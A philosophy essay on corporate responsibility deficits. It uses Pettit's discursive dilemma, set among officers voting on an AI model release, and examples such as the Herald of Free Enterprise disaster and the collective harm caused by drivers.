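Sometimes a group does something terrible and no member seems to deserve much blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility deficit. Philip Pettit has argued that it can arise even when everyone in a company behaves sensibly, because of the way the company combines their opinions. Imagine three officers at an AI company whose policy is to release a model if most of them answer yes to each of three questions:

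| | Are the tests reliable? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Are the benefits large? | Own view on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Officer B | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Officer C | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Against |

Each officer thinks that a model should meet all three conditions to be released, and that this one fails at least one of them. But for each condition, a majority of the officers thinks the model meets it, so the policy requires the company to release it. If the model then causes a disaster, all three officers can truthfully say that they were against releasing it.

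Pettit would hold the company itself responsible. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, he argues that corporations are conversable agents, and that conversable agents are fit to be held responsible for what they do. A conversable agent is roughly one that others can reason with, because it can state its views, make commitments and live up to them. In earlier work, Pettit argued that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can understand which is which, and has enough control to act on that understanding. A well-organised company can meet all three conditions. Christian List, who developed much of this theory with Pettit, also asks about the responsibility of states, courts and universities.

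*The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* accepts for the sake of argument that corporations could bear moral responsibility, but opposes holding them morally responsible. It argues that doing so achieves nothing useful that we couldn't achieve in other ways and conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society. The first point has some force, because a government can fine a company, change its rules or close it without deciding whether it is morally guilty.

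It is also easy to declare a deficit too soon. The three officers could have noticed that none of them wanted the release, and asked for a vote on that. Someone wrote the policy, and someone should have checked what would happen under it when the officers disagreed. One of Pettit's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An inquiry found careless practices throughout the company. Prosecutors charged seven people and the company with manslaughter, but the case collapsed, partly because they couldn't show that the senior managers should have recognised an obvious risk. Ferries had sailed with open doors before, but poor communication within the company helped keep its managers from finding out. Managers who fail to make sure they hear about danger are to blame for that failure, even if a court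 can't convict them.

Pettit's answer is most useful when the people who made the decision have gone. If the officers who wrote a bad release policy retired years ago and their successors followed it in good faith, there may be nobody left at the company who deserves much blame. But the company still exists, and it can apologise, pay compensation and change the policy. If responsibility isn't a fixed quantity to be divided, blaming the company doesn't make a chief executive who knowingly approved a dangerous model any less culpable.

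The world's drivers are a group in Parfit's sense, because they cause harm together, but not in Pettit's, because they have no policy, no officers and no way of making a decision. We can ask OpenAI why it released a model and get an answer, but nobody can answer for a billion motorists. Parfit's principle can give each driver a reason not to join in. But if the drivers' individual faults seem too small for the damage, the principle doesn't provide anyone else who could take the remaining blame.

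The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that a random group of people, such as train passengers who see one passenger attack another, can be responsible for failing to organise themselves when it is obvious that they should. Seven passengers can organise themselves in seconds, and a handful of AI companies could do it in weeks. A billion drivers can only do it through their governments, which have procedures for making decisions and could tax petrol or build railways on the drivers' behalf. A country's drivers can therefore act together through a government that can be held responsible, but no government can act for all the drivers in the world.
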